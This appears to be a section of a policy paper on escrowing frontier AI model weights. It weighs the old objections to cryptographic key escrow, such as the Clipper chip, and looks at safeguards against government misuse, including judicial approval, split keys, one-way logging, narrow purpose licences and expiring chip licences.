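### The older objection to key escrow

Cryptographers have long opposed the escrow of encryption keys. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could have combined the halves to listen to calls. In a 1997 report, a group of leading cryptographers objected that any such system creates a new way to reach the protected information and a valuable target, both of which criminals or foreign spies could exploit.

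The objection also applies to weights, because escrow adds a place to attack and people to bribe. RAND's ban on alternative ways to recover a key reflects much the same concern. The risk grows with the number of deposits. If ten governments held separate copies and each copy had a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10 percent.

However, this objection is weaker for model weights. Two people on an encrypted call can keep the key to themselves, so a third holder makes their security fundamentally worse. A frontier developer already has its weights on thousands of chips, within reach of employees and attackers. A sealed copy with a split key adds some risk, but perhaps less than one more data centre would.

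The Clipper system would also have had to protect keys for millions of devices and supply them quickly and secretly to many investigators. An escrow agent for weights would hold a few deposits and release them rarely, after notice to the developer, so it could use procedures too slow for wiretapping.

Stealing escrowed weights would be worse than stealing a telephone key in one respect, because the key exposes one user's calls, while the weights give away the whole model permanently. The objection is therefore a strong argument against many separate deposits and against running copies with weak security, but a weaker one against a single well-guarded deposit, which several allied governments might share.

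### Misuse by the beneficiary

A government that lawfully obtains the weights can fine-tune away the model's refusals and ignore a licence that forbids certain uses, such as the mass surveillance at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Yang and colleagues observe that open-weight releases without technical safeguards rely solely on legal agreements to prevent misuse. The same would be true of an escrow release.

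#### The case for vendor limits

The developer usually knows the most about what its model can do and how it fails. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. A government that removes those safeguards may not understand them.

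Vendor limits can also restrain a government where the law does not yet do so. Surveilling a whole population once required thousands of officials, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. A model without refusals could do much of their work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei thinks powerful AI could be abused in democracies too, and that he supports legislation to protect civil liberties. He has an obvious interest in keeping control of Anthropic's products, but the concern does not depend on who raises it.

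#### The case for public authority

Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. A developer may set limits for commercial or political reasons, change them without notice, or apply them to one customer and not another. If a use is dangerous enough to forbid, a legislature should forbid it for every supplier, because otherwise a government can buy from a less careful company. The argument is even stronger when the developer is foreign, because its limits then restrict another country's elected government.

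Both arguments are reasonable while the developer is supplying the model. If the weights are released because the developer is insolvent, the case for relying on vendor limits is much weaker, because there may be no vendor left to enforce them. The right to enforce the licence might belong to whoever bought the company's assets, or to a trustee, whose duty is to the creditors. A developer that cares about misuse should therefore want checks in the escrow agreement that would still work if it went out of business.

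#### Possible checks

A judge could approve the release and the purposes for which the government may use the model. In an emergency, the judge could give provisional approval within hours and hold a full hearing later. The parties could enforce the need for approval by giving a court one half of the key and splitting the other half among four holders, any two of whom could reconstruct that half. But the court could then block every release. Under the table's assumptions, the chance of a timely release would fall from 99.1 to 89.7 percent, so the court would need a deputy with a spare copy of its half.

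Logging would help an inspector see what the government did with the model. RAND recommends sending logs over a one-way link to a separate network, where the people being monitored cannot edit them. The chat service for one million staff would process about 92 billion tokens a day, or roughly 370 GB of text. That is cheap to store but far too much to read, so inspectors would have to rely on samples and automatic alerts. The logs would contain taxpayers' letters and would need nearly as much protection as the model. Inspectors of secret military work would need security clearances and the independence to report what they found, perhaps to a parliamentary committee.

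Purpose limits are easiest to enforce when they are narrow. An inspector can recognise a violation of a licence for summarising tax correspondence, whereas a licence for "government use" excludes almost nothing. With the narrower licence, the agency can also restrict the model to the accounts and databases needed for that work. Fine-tuning needs a separate rule, which might require the government to show an inspector the training examples and repeat the safety tests before using the changed model.

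The parties could also make permission to run the model expire. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing, in which a chip stops or slows down after a set amount of computation unless an outside authority renews its licence. This works without an internet connection. If three of the five key holders had to renew the licence every ninety days, they could end a clear abuse by refusing to renew it, but they could also shut down a public service by mistake or under foreign pressure. Escrow is supposed to remove that kind of dependence. A licence that continued unless three holders objected would be safer for the service, but a government that controlled the building housing the chips could prevent the objection from reaching them.
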